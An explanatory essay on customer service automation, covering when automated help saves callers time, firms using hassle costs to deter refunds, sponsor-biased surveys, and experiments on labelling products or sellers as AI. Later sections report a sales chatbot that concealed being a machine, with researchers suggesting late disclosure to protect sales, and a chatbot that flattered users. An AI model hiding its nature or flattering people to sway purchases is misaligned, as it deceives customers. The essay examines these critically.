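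The rule did badly at first because the model's probabilities were unreliable. With a fixed threshold of 50%, about 28% of the model's offers were unwanted. With a threshold that depended on the estimated need for help, 32% were unwanted, and the model also missed more of the moments when help was welcome. The rule worked best only after Fu and colleagues had trained the model to give better probabilities and had it use more computation on borderline cases. The share of unwanted offers then fell to 23%. These results make Sinofsky's doubt that Lumière's method would have worked across the whole of Office look more reasonable, since a threshold that varies with estimated need can do worse than a fixed one when the probabilities are unreliable.

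Automated help also benefits some people more than others, and burdens some more. Someone who likes to work alone may reject even perfect advice. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier designed a writing aid that tried to infer how frustrated, needy, easily distracted and independent its user was, and suggested words only when it predicted that the person would benefit. The idea is sensible, but apart from simulations, they tried the finished system on only four people.

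Current language models still offer too much help. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses by ten models to invented everyday situations in which nobody had asked for anything. They accepted 73% of the best model's responses. Of all the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. The two best models did nothing about 30% of the time, while one that almost never held back had only 55% of its responses accepted. The share of premature help depends partly on the test, because *HALO* includes by design moments when it was too soon to act. The annotators were also judging help for fictional people, so the study did not measure how much unwanted help annoys real users.

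Measuring everything in time makes the costs less subjective. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) does this for GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. Copilot should show a suggestion only if the programmer can expect to check and edit it faster than she could write the code herself. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to write a line and 10 seconds to read a suggestion, and a good suggestion needs no editing. If one suggestion in three is good, she spends 10 seconds reading and, two times out of three, another 30 seconds writing. That averages 30 seconds per line, the same as without Copilot. If only one suggestion in four were good, the average would rise to 32.5 seconds, and she would be faster without Copilot.

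### When a machine saves the caller time

The same arithmetic applies to phone calls. Suppose a machine takes t minutes and solves the caller's problem with probability s. If it fails, she needs a person, who takes w minutes including the queue. Trying the machine first takes t + (1 − s)w minutes on average, while going directly to a person takes w. The machine saves her time only if t + (1 − s)w < w, which simplifies to

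s > t/w.

If the machine takes 4 minutes and a person takes 12 during a busy period, trying the machine first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. At a success rate of 50%, trying it first takes 10 minutes on average and saves 2. At 25%, it takes 13 minutes and wastes 1. On a quiet morning, when a person would take only 6 minutes, the machine has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time, so one that succeeds half the time would waste a minute on average.

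Call times can vary widely around the average. With a success rate of 50%, half the callers finish in 4 minutes and the other half spend 16. Callers also differ in how likely the machine is to help them. Suppose half have simple requests that it handles 90% of the time, and half have unusual problems that it handles 10% of the time. The first group would average 5.2 minutes and the second 14.8. A caller with an unusual problem who presses zero immediately is acting reasonably, because for her the machine is a waste of time. Paul English's rule that callers should always be able to press zero would suit both groups, provided callers could tell which group they were in.

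The condition assumes that the machine takes as long to fail as to succeed, that the caller joins the queue for a human agent only after the machine fails, and that the agent always solves the problem. It also assumes that the caller notices when the machine gives a wrong answer. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people choose this way.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a minute is equally unpleasant wherever the caller spends it. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers and found that they strongly disliked "cold" transfers, in which the customer is passed on without any explanation of her problem. They preferred "warm" transfers, in which the explanation is passed on too, even if that meant a longer wait. In a numerical example, Dada and colleagues therefore weighted time after a cold transfer twice as heavily as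 time before it, and time after a warm transfer 1.25 times as heavily.

If every minute after a failure counts k times, the caller gains from trying the machine only if its probability of success is more than 1 − (1 − t/w)/k. When t is 4 minutes and w is 12, these weights raise the threshold from 33% to 47% for a warm transfer and 67% for a cold one. With cold transfers, even a machine that took no time would have to succeed more than half the time. The weights are illustrative, but they suggest that some dislike of machines may be dislike of what happens when they fail.

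Dada and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey that found chatbots resolved 30-40% of customers' requests in most consumer settings. In the example, a chatbot with that resolution rate would roughly break even on time alone, and fall well short if its failures led to cold transfers. Newer systems may do better, but customers who learned to avoid chatbots in those years had good reason.

### When the company gains and the caller loses

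If the machine costs the company 50 cents per call and a person costs $5, sending everyone to the machine first saves money as long as it succeeds more than 10% of the time. The caller in the example saves time only if it succeeds more than 33% of the time. Between those rates, the company gains and she loses. At 25%, the company saves an average of 75 cents per call and she loses an average of one minute. This can happen without any ill will if the company leaves her time out of its calculation.

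A company may also have a reason to want a customer to give up. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019, *Marketing Science*) models a service desk with two levels. Agents at the first level can pay out little or nothing. A customer who wants a larger refund has to insist on speaking to a manager, which takes time and is annoying. Dukes and Zhu call this burden a hassle cost. People with less serious complaints, and some with false ones, decide it isn't worth the trouble. The company can make more profit this way than with a desk that simply pays valid claims.

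A much simpler version than theirs shows the logic. Suppose the company owes a customer a refund of r, and getting it would cost her h in time and annoyance. If r is less than h, she gives up. The company keeps the refund, but there is a chance d that the experience makes her leave, and with her would go a future profit of V. The obstacle therefore pays when

dV < r < h.

A customer seeking a $30 refund gives up because getting it would take $40 worth of trouble. If she would have brought in another $200 of profit and has a 10% chance of leaving, the company saves $30 and loses $20 on average, so it comes out $10 ahead. If the chance of leaving is 30%, it loses $60 on average to save $30 and should have paid her.

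Making customers work for refunds is profitable when complaining is laborious and few customers will leave. In *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (2016), a summary of an earlier version of the model, Dukes also found that companies should give first-level agents more authority over expensive products. The simple version suggests that this is because a customer owed $800 will not be put off by $40 worth of trouble, so the obstacle mostly makes her angry.

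Customers are less likely to leave a company over bad service if they have nowhere better to go. Dukes and Zhu use this to explain why airlines, cable companies and internet providers do so badly in surveys, in The Conversation's *Why bad customer service won't improve anytime soon*. Companies that depend on keeping customers for years have more to lose. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that these companies put fewer obstacles in the way of refunds, but probably charge more to cover them.

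The model was about human agents, but Dukes and Zhu argue that phone menus, hold queues and chatbots deter people in the same way. They also describe systems that gauge a caller's anger from the tone and pace of her voice and transfer her to an experienced employee if she seems likely to leave. "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode," Zhu said in Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020). In terms of the simple version, these systems estimate d for each caller.

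This diagnosis differs from Horvitz's. Microsoft gained nothing when Clippy interrupted someone who knew how to write a letter. It had misjudged what people wanted, and better information about them would have helped both Microsoft and its users. A company that profits from abandoned claims may understand its customers very well, and better information could help it identify the ones it can safely ignore.

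The evidence that companies do this on purpose is less developed than the model. Dukes and Zhu studied more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel and interviewed call center managers. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) reports that an Indian call center serving a seller of language courses forbade its first-level agents to give refunds. Customers who insisted had to phone the American headquarters during business hours. But the Star Tribune notes that the two researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure service across industries. They became interested in the subject after Zhu had a bad experience with an airline and Dukes had one with a bank.

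A laborious process can have innocent explanations. Calls arrive unpredictably, so some queues are unavoidable, and a company has to check claims somehow. Making customers bring a laptop to the shop to prove that it is broken will stop people who are lying, but also some who live far away. A useful test would be to compare different calls to the same company. If the company is simply bad at building phone systems, people who want to buy something should have about as much trouble as people who want a refund.

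### Lower prices and longer hours

Companies can reply that customers share in the savings. In the example with a 25% success rate, the caller lost one minute and the company saved 75 cents, or $45 per hour of the caller's time. Many people would accept that deal if the 75 cents came off their bill.

Whether companies pass on the savings from automated help depends largely on competition. A company that might lose customers to a cheaper rival has a reason to pass them on. One whose customers can't easily leave can keep the savings, and it also risks the least by annoying people. Money saved on refunds comes from other customers who had valid claims. In Dukes's early version of the model, higher hassle costs raised both prices and profits, so the people who find complaining hardest don't get a discount in return.

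The argument about opening hours is stronger. If a woman wants to cancel a lost bank card at eleven at night and the office opens at nine, she would have to wait ten hours without the machine. With w at 600 minutes and t at 4, a machine that worked even 1% of the time would be worth trying. Machines can also answer any number of people at once, which matters most when many people call.

A chatbot may improve the service that employees give. In one of Dada and colleagues' numerical examples, a company without a chatbot made the most profit by employing three agents who passed each customer on after one failed attempt. Once it added a chatbot that solved about 30% of requests, it made more profit if the agents worked on each problem until they solved it. The better service attracted more customers, and profit per period rose from 1.70 to 2.70. But when wages were higher and the chatbot cost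 less to improve, the most profitable design had no human agents at the first stage, even though the chatbot failed with 41% of customers and sent them on by cold transfer.

Customers in this model know how well the chatbot and the agents perform, and they can choose between them or go elsewhere. The company has to offer good service or lose business. A tax office or a town's only cable provider doesn't face that pressure.

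## What surveys of customers show

Surveys can record what customers think of a company's automated service even when those customers have no rival company to switch to. In most surveys, a majority say they would rather deal with a person. But many of the sponsors sell replacements for the systems people complain about, and the results vary widely with the wording of the question.

### Phone menus from 1997 to 2019

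James Katz, a communication researcher, led an early study of how Americans reacted to phone menus. He and his colleagues found in 1997 that most people wanted to deal with a person rather than a machine, according to The Conversation.

A 2003 survey for the speech company Nuance found much more favorable views. Nine in ten people said they got more value from speaking to a phone system than from pressing keys, a Nuance manager says in Speech Technology's *Judy Levine, Telecommunications Marketing Principal, Nuance Communications*. The polling firm Harris Interactive interviewed 326 people, all of whom had completed a transaction by speech in the previous three months, so the survey excluded anyone who had tried a speech system and never got it to work. Levine adds that Harris did not specifically ask what people thought of companies that make it hard to reach an employee.

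Dean (2008), in *What's wrong with IVR self‐service*, questioned roughly equal numbers of men and women in three age groups. They strongly preferred a human operator. They thought that automated calls took longer and were less tailored to their needs, and that companies had installed the systems mainly for their own benefit. They also disliked being unable to choose a person at the start. Yet their satisfaction depended mostly on how fast the transaction was. People may therefore believe that a phone menu serves the company and still be satisfied with it when it is quick.

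In early 2011 Liel Leibovitz of New York University surveyed 408 people for Interactions, a company that sells an alternative to ordinary phone menus. According to Interactions' *Consumer Study Finds Overwhelming Dissatisfaction with IVR* (2011), 83% thought phone menus had no benefit or only saved the company money. ICMI's *Automatically Frustrated* reports that 66.8% preferred a customer service representative, 23.4% the company's website, 18.5% web chat and 15.7% the phone menu; people could choose more than one. An analyst suggested in Opus Research's *Two Vendor Studies Breed Introspection for Multimodal Contact Center Operators* (2011) that the last figure might mean only that phone menus suit about 15% of the occasions when people contact a company.

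Leibovitz surveyed more than 2,100 adults for Interactions in 2012. In *Research Reveals Consequences Of Companies' Poor Automated Phone Systems* (2012), Interactions reported that 83% would avoid or leave a company after a bad experience with its phone menu. It also reported preferences of 67%, 23%, 18% and 16% for the same four kinds of service as in the 2011 survey. Two separate samples would very rarely agree so closely on all four, so Interactions probably reused the 2011 results.

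Interactions also funded a survey of 1,321 Americans by Katz, Jacob Groshek and Jill Walsh at a center affiliated with Boston University. The researchers matched their online sample to the US population and asked about people's most recent contact with customer service, so respondents were less likely to answer from memories of their worst call. When that contact began, 90% wanted a live agent. Only 10% were satisfied with the phone menu, and 3% liked using it. The 10% is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction with the menus than the 3%, because few people enjoy sorting out a bill by any method.

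Interactions, the sponsor, and the researchers drew different lessons. Interactions wrote that traditional phone menus "still have the lowest score". *Consumers Dissatisfied With Interactive Voice Response* (Eddy, 2016) reported that an Interactions vice president saw a shift toward virtual assistants that communicate "just like a human". The researchers reported that virtual assistants such as Siri had the worst average rating of any kind of service, and that 19% of people called them "miserable". Siri differs from the assistants Interactions sold to companies, but the result hardly suggests that customers wanted more machines to talk to. Email and instant messaging ranked behind only live phone agents and in-person service. Customers liked seeing that someone was apparently typing a reply.

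Two more surveys followed in 2019. *Nearly 90% of People Prefer Speaking to a Live Customer Service Agent* (Panko, 2019) describes one by Clutch, a company that reviews business services, of 501 people who had phoned a business at least three times in six months. It found that 88% preferred speaking to a live agent "instead of navigating a phone menu". Clutch was comparing a live agent with navigating a menu, not with getting a quick automated answer, so the high figure isn't surprising. When people ranked their frustrations, 69% put irrelevant options in their top three, 67% put being unable to describe their problem fully, and 43% put the lack of human interaction.

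Vonage (2019) commissioned a survey of 2,010 Americans, in which 61% said reaching a phone menu made for a poor experience and 13% said it made for a positive one. Vonage's headline was that 51% had abandoned a business because they reached a menu, costing the business $262 per customer each year. But someone who once gave up on a restaurant's phone line could truthfully say yes to this, so the 51% figure doesn't mean that half of a bank's customers would close their accounts over a phone menu.

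### AI service in 2025 and 2026

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,031 Australians for Twilio in August and September 2025. Twilio (2025) reports that 53% considered themselves patient with AI chatbots and 54% with automated voice menus, compared with 88% for live chat and 90% for phone calls with human agents. Self-reported patience is only a rough guide to how people feel about a service, but the four figures can be compared because the same people answered the same question about each.

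The advisory firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including people contacting a supplier for their employer. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gartner, 2026). Customers might also hesitate to call again after speaking to a rude employee, but Gartner gives no comparable figure for human service.

Gartner also points out that 49% were willing to use a chatbot but only 7% had used one in their most recent contact with a company. Its analyst, Eric Keller, blames the gap on earlier failures. That may be part of the reason, but the 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, so some of them probably never had the chance.

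Many of these customers were using AI anyway. They were about three times as likely to have turned to an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their latest service problem as to the company's own chatbot. Gartner (2026) found that use of outside tools for this purpose nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to get a refund can't object strongly to machines or to the word "AI". She may find its answers better than the company's, like being able to close it whenever she wants, or trust it more because the company that owes her the refund doesn't control it.

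General attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether people will use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization that sells no AI products. In the survey, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the question's wording had changed slightly. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, even though younger people use AI more. Lack of interest was the most common major reason for not using chatbots, cited by about six in ten non-users, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy.

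Parloa, which sells AI service agents, commissioned a poll of 1,001 US adults who had contacted customer service in the previous year. Parloa (2026) says on its website that phone menus fail to resolve problems consistently for 93% of people. According to its press release (Parloa, 2026), only 6.7% said that phone menus consistently solved their problems. Just over 45% said that the menus sometimes helped but rarely solved anything fully, and 14% said they were never useful. About a third must have given some other answer, and Parloa includes them in the 93% too.

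Parloa's website and press release sometimes report the poll differently. According to the website, 60.1% of people would repeat themselves only once before giving up, but in the press release the same 60.1% would do so "at most twice". The website also reports that 61.2% yell at an automated system to reach a person faster. In the press release, 53.6% had tried to get around a system, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person", or about 24% of everyone polled. The yelling figures may come from separate questions, but small differences between Parloa's percentages don't deserve much weight.

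Twilio published another survey in October 2026, of 7,652 people in 18 markets. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians shun AI customer service for human help*, reports that 83% of Australians try to avoid AI agents and reach a person. On average they spend 101 seconds doing this, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds. Avoiding AI may still be reasonable, because only 25% of Australians said that AI agents fully resolve their query most or all of the time, and customers whose problems the AI can't solve gain nothing by trying it first. Few people time such things, so both averages probably come from guesses.

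Australians are also unrepresentative of customers elsewhere. When a company sent them to a bot instead of a person, 57% felt frustrated or undervalued, the highest share in any of the 18 markets, compared with 37% globally.

### Has the dislike changed?

No two of these surveys from different years used the same question, so they can't show whether people dislike AI service more or less than they disliked phone menus. The table gives the question from each survey that is closest to whether people prefer to be served by a person.

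| Source | Year and country | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMI | 2011, US | Preferred a representative (several answers allowed) | 66.8% |
| The Conversation | Reported 2016, US | Wanted a live agent at the start of their latest contact | 90% |
| Panko | 2019, US | Preferred a live agent to navigating a phone menu | 88% |
| Twilio | 2025, Australia | Preferred to start with a person, even if it took longer | 49% |
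| Parloa | 2026, US | Would wait longer for a person to make sure of a solution | 66.6% |
| Lagonsin | 2026, Australia | Try to avoid AI agents and reach a person | 83% |

The two Australian figures, 49% in 2025 and 83% in 2026, are not good evidence that dislike grew, because only the 2025 question made people accept a longer wait in return for a person. In the 2026 survey, 40% of Australians said they were less likely to choose a chatbot than a year earlier. That could be a real change, but it means little without the share who had become more likely to choose one.

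BizTechReports' *64% of Customers Would Prefer That Companies Didn't Use AI* describes an earlier Gartner survey, in which nearly two-thirds of customers wanted companies to keep AI out of customer service. In 2026, half of the customers Gartner surveyed said that companies' use of generative AI made their interactions easier. A person could easily agree with both statements. Keller told CX Dive that the split was not new, and that about half of customers had been enthusiastic about self-service for a while.

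The best comparison is Twilio's 2025 question about patience, where the results for chatbots and phone menus were within a point of each other. It compares the two technologies at one time and in one country, but it gives no sign that calling a system AI made it more or less bearable than the menu it was replacing.

### What the sponsors were selling

Companies that sponsor surveys tend to find demand for what they sell. Nuance, which sold speech systems, found that people valued them. VoiceObjects, which made software for phone self-service, sponsored a survey of more than 10,000 users. Speech Technology's *VoiceObjects Study Finds Callers Prefer Personalized Service* reports that 77% would prefer phone applications that remembered them or offered personalized menus. Interactions and Parloa, which sell products meant to replace phone menus, found that people were fed up with those menus.

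Companies can change what a survey appears to show, without inventing any answers, by grouping the answers differently. *State of IVR Customer Experience*, by the software company eGain, reports that 88% of 500 people found phone menus "not intelligent enough". That total includes the 50% who found them "somewhat intelligent". A company that sells phone menus could have counted that 50% as positive answers and reported that most people found the menus intelligent.

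Dean also found a preference for a person in an academic study, so sponsorship alone does not explain it. The research firm Forrester asked 5,000 customers which kind of service they preferred. According to Speech Technology's *Forrester Research Finds Disservice in Self-Service*, 45% chose a phone agent, 36% chose going to a store and 2% chose an automated phone system. Forrester sells advice on customer service, so it may gain from reports of poor service, but it had no particular machine to promote. The sponsored surveys are more reliable on whether people were unhappy than on what would make them happy.

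### What the questions leave out

Twilio (2025) found that 67% of people who had dealt with an AI agent in the past three months were satisfied, compared with 45% of those whose last experience was longer ago. Twilio concluded that satisfaction was improving quickly. The systems may well have improved, but the same gap would appear if people forgot ordinary chats faster than infuriating ones. People who were happy with an AI agent may also have gone back to it sooner, which would put more of them in the recent group.

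Many of the questions also don't mention the wait for a person. In a survey by the consulting firm PwC, reported in strategy+business' *Closing the Gap between What Consumers Want and What They Get*, 71% of Americans said they would rather interact with a human than with a chatbot or other automated process. A real caller often has to choose between a machine now and a person in twenty minutes. When Twilio mentioned a longer wait, only 49% of Australians still preferred to start with a person. In Twilio's 2026 survey, a third of respondents said they would prefer AI to a person if it solved their problem faster. Still, respondents in Twilio's *Inside the Conversational AI Revolution* were willing to wait longer for a person (up to 8.5 minutes) than for AI (up to 4.3 minutes).

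Preferences also depend on what the call is about. Answering Service Care's *Should This Call Be AI or Human?* asked Americans about 16 kinds of call. About 30% preferred AI for routine calls, such as checking store hours or tracking a delivery, while 55% wanted a human for suspected fraud. The sponsor is an answering service, so it has a reason to emphasize calls that need a person. But Twilio, which sells software for AI agents, found a similar pattern in Australia, where 71% trusted AI to process a return and 42% trusted it with a medical question.

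Customers may want to be able to reach a person without wanting to start with one. In Gartner (2026), 87% of customers considered it essential that companies using generative AI offer a human agent, including many of the 50% who found service easier with AI. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person if necessary. This suggests that what people call a dislike of AI service is partly a fear of getting stuck in it. In an older survey cited by YouGov, which addressed this fear more directly, 52% of 2,000 US adults were frustrated by businesses that gave them "no option for a human interaction".

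Parloa's poll went furthest in asking about a better automated system. 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace one that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa concludes that resistance to automation is "fundamentally a performance problem". The 66.6% who preferred to wait for a person are weaker evidence against this view than they appear, because the choice was between a person who could fully solve the problem and faster automated help with "minor accuracy trade-offs". Many of them may have chosen the person to get a correct answer.

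But only 44% said the result was all they cared about, so performance may not be everything. The 85% who said they were likely to accept the system include people who were only "somewhat" likely to. Most of them had probably never used such a system, and it is easy to say you would accept one that works.

A company that builds a better chatbot may struggle to get people to try it. Suppose 100 customers use a chatbot that fails 40 of them, and all 40 count it as a bad experience. If they behave as Gartner's respondents said they would, about 29 of them will not try a chatbot again. Those 29 would still ask for a person even if the company replaced the chatbot a month later with one that solved nine problems in ten.

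## Experiments on telling people that a product or seller is AI

Customers who say in a survey that they avoid AI agents may dislike the idea of AI, or they may have dealt with bad ones. To separate these causes, researchers show all participants the same product, or connect them all to the same machine, and tell only some of them that it is AI.

### "AI" in a product description

Mesut Cicek and Dogan Gursoy of Washington State University and Lu Lu of Temple University ran six experiments on how the term "artificial intelligence" in a product description affects people's willingness to buy. The experiments included more than 1,000 American adults in total, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). In one experiment, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that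 only one group's version included the term. That group said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers found the same result in all eight categories of product and service they tested.

Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. According to the university, their description left out the AI term. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* says "AI-powered" was compared with "new technology", while in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?* (Rogelberg, 2024), Gursoy said the other phrase was "high tech". If an "AI-powered" television does worse than one with no slogan, the term puts people off, but if it does worse than a "new technology" television, "AI-powered" may just be the weaker of two slogans.

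Cicek and his colleagues attribute the effect to lower emotional trust, a gut feeling of confidence in a product that goes beyond a judgment about whether it works. People who saw the term reported less of this trust, and people who reported less trust were less inclined to buy. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomized only the wording, so the lower trust may be a result of not wanting the product. Someone who has already decided against a television may report trusting it less for that reason.

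The effect was larger for risky purchases, such as cars and tools for diagnosing illness, than for vacuum cleaners or customer service. People have more to lose if a car fails, but "AI" also changes what they think they are buying. An "AI-powered" diagnosis suggests that a program will decide what is wrong with them instead of a doctor, whereas an "AI-powered" vacuum cleaner still cleans the floor. For the riskier products, people may have been rejecting what they thought the product would do, not just the word "AI".

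Gursoy gave Rogelberg two explanations. One was that AI threatens people's sense of themselves, because "nothing's supposed to be more intelligent than us." The other was that shoppers wonder why they need AI in a coffee maker. These shoppers may not fear AI and may just not want to pay for a useless feature.

People can also take the term as a claim of quality. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment based on Fitts' law, which predicts how long people take to point at a target. The AI label raised people's expectations of how well they would perform, but did not improve their performance or how usable they found the system. A company that adds the label might therefore sell more at first, but then disappoint customers who would have been content with the same product if they had expected less.

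People prefer a machine to a human in some roles. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study in which 396 people considered a company that used either an AI or a human to make sure it behaved morally. Their intention to buy averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human for products that raised few moral concerns, and 4.86 and 4.48 for products that raised more. This result is evidence against a general dislike of machines in human roles. Perhaps people expect a machine to be harder to pressure than an employee.

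### Intending to buy and buying

When researchers change one phrase in a short product description and then ask people whether they would buy the product, they draw attention to that phrase. People also lose nothing by saying they would not buy an AI television. In a shop, they would also be thinking about the price, the picture and the size of their living room, and the word "AI" might hardly matter.

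*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies that used real money and recruited a total of 1,025 Americans to make or buy simple computer games. Makers told an AI coding agent what changes they wanted, while an AI designed other games on its own. Buyers tried a game and stated how much they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of a plainer version. The payment rules gave buyers an incentive to answer honestly.

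Buyers who were not told whether a person or an AI had designed each game were willing to pay 6.8 cents more on average for the AI's games. Among buyers who were told, the difference was 6.0 cents, so the information had no detectable effect. These buyers had noticed the information, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of the games. The uninformed buyers had not guessed which games were the AI's. They put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human games.

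However, the human designers had also used AI, so every game in the experiment was partly machine-made. The result shows that buyers would not pay extra for a person's ideas, but the experiment did not test what they would pay for a game made without any AI. People may also be more wary of AI involvement in a car than in a minute of entertainment.

AI disclosure reduced click-through rates on advertisements by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade report on a meta-analysis. If 10% of viewers would otherwise have clicked, that is a loss of more than a fifth of the clicks. People took the disclosure as a sign that the ad had taken little effort, and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the ad emphasized the efficiency of machines.

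Steam, the largest online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found that negative reviews of games with a disclosure contained more criticism of AI than negative reviews of comparable games without one. Yet *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found that games from 2024 and 2025 with a disclosure had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical of independent games. Both results may understate how much players dislike these games, because players who refuse to buy anything made with AI will not usually review them. The reviewers who criticized AI may also have been objecting to the games' artwork, which they could see without a disclosure.

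### When the salesperson is a machine

A customer who reads an AI label on a television learns something about the product, but one who is told during a conversation that the seller is AI learns that she was wrong to think she was talking to a person. She may then stop being polite, doubt that the machine can understand her circumstances, or hang up.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, measured the effect of telling customers that a caller was a chatbot on real sales calls. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to six groups, and the company phoned them to sell loan renewals. One group spoke to proficient human workers, one to inexperienced workers, and the other four to a voice chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), an announcement by the journal's publisher,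 the company either never told these customers that the caller was a chatbot or told them at the start of the conversation, after it, or after a purchase.

When customers weren't told that the chatbot was a machine, it sold as much as the proficient workers and about four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Hypothetically, if 20 in every 100 customers bought from the undisclosed chatbot, only about four would have bought from the disclosed one, roughly as many as would have bought from an inexperienced worker.

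The chatbot followed the same tightly structured script in both cases, so poor help cannot explain the fall. Customers who knew it was a machine were curt, ended calls sooner and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues conclude that customers had a subjective bias against machines. That is the simplest reading, but customers also had some reason for their low opinion, because most automated callers in 2019 could do little beyond their script and customers could not know at the start of the call that this one was any better. People with more experience of AI reacted less negatively.

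The company was also calling these customers to sell them something, so they could hang up without losing anything. Someone who calls about a wrong charge on a bill has a reason to put up with a machine. Some of those who hung up may have disliked automated sales calls without minding machines elsewhere.

Later disclosure did less damage to sales, partly because of the experiment's design. Telling customers after they have bought cannot prevent the purchase, although it could make them regret or cancel it. The group told after the conversation is more informative, because they had heard the offer before they learned that the seller was AI. The publisher's announcement attributes the drop of nearly 80% to any disclosure before purchase, but in the paper that figure is for disclosure before the conversation.

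A larger field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller negative effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine. The two percentages measure different things, since responding to a call is a smaller step than buying a loan. The drivers also had more reason to stay on the line, because the chatbot was offering them work.

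The nearest comparison for current language models is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which tested a sales agent called Javo on 20 websites that also had human staff answering live chats. The websites sold furniture, beauty products, hotel rooms and holiday rentals. Javo's greeting identified it as an AI. Among visitors who sent at least one message, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo bought or booked something or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

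No visitor used an undisclosed version of Javo, so the trial did not measure the effect of disclosure. But if disclosure still removed 80% of sales, an undisclosed Javo would have had to sell about five times as well as experienced human staff. That is hard to believe, so disclosure probably reduced sales by far less in this setting. The comparison may miss part of the reduction because it leaves out people who never sent a message, some of whom may have been put off by the greeting. Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and reports no independent review of the statistics.

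### Telling people what they already know

Disclosure may matter less now because fewer people are surprised by it. In a UK experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label knew that they had been talking to a chatbot, and almost 30% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Among 2,610 participants, a plain notice that the chatbot was AI did not significantly change what people thought of it. A notice about the flattery slightly reduced their trust, presumably because it told them something new.

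Phone calls may be different, since a good synthetic voice can still pass for a person. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with a working sales chatbot that made no mistakes. Reminders during the chat that it was a machine reduced their trust in the company, and with it their intention to buy. This happened even among participants who had known from the start, so surprise doesn't fully explain the reaction.

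*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI less favorably by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, then about 56% of the time a random person who dealt with AI would be less favorable than a random person who did not, where 50% would mean no difference. People were most negative about robots, and more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. The dislike was weaker in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones.

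Those recent experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may have continued or reversed since. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings. Almost all the results compared AI with a human, so the average reflects how people feel about losing the human as well as about the word "AI".

### Honesty and lost sales

By Luo and colleagues' figures, the lender could sell about five times as much by concealing the chatbot as by announcing it at the start of the call. Luo argues in the INFORMS announcement that chatbots can benefit customers too, because savings on labor allow lower prices. If the offer was good, some people who hung up missed out. But a customer may want advice from someone who can understand an unusual situation and answer for a mistake, and a company that conceals the chatbot decides for her that this doesn't matter.

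Late disclosure, which Luo and colleagues suggest to protect sales, does little to resolve the conflict. It works best for the company when the customer learns that the caller is AI too late for it to affect her decision. Telling her after the conversation but before she decides would be fairer, although she would still have confided in the caller believing it was human.

Hiding the use of AI can also backfire. In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it actually did. Their intention to buy averaged 1.95 when the company denied using AI but used it, and 3.06 when it truthfully said that it used none. Some of that gap may be a reaction to the AI rather than to the lie. But falsely claiming to use AI did not significantly lower people's intention to buy, so they were not simply punishing dishonesty.

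Being open about AI use does not seem to help much either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organizations that disclosed their use of AI lost trust because others saw the practice as less legitimate. The loss was smaller among people with a positive view of AI. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a company cannot expect customers to be more forgiving when the law requires the notice. A legal requirement would at least stop honest companies from losing sales to rivals that don't disclose their use of AI.

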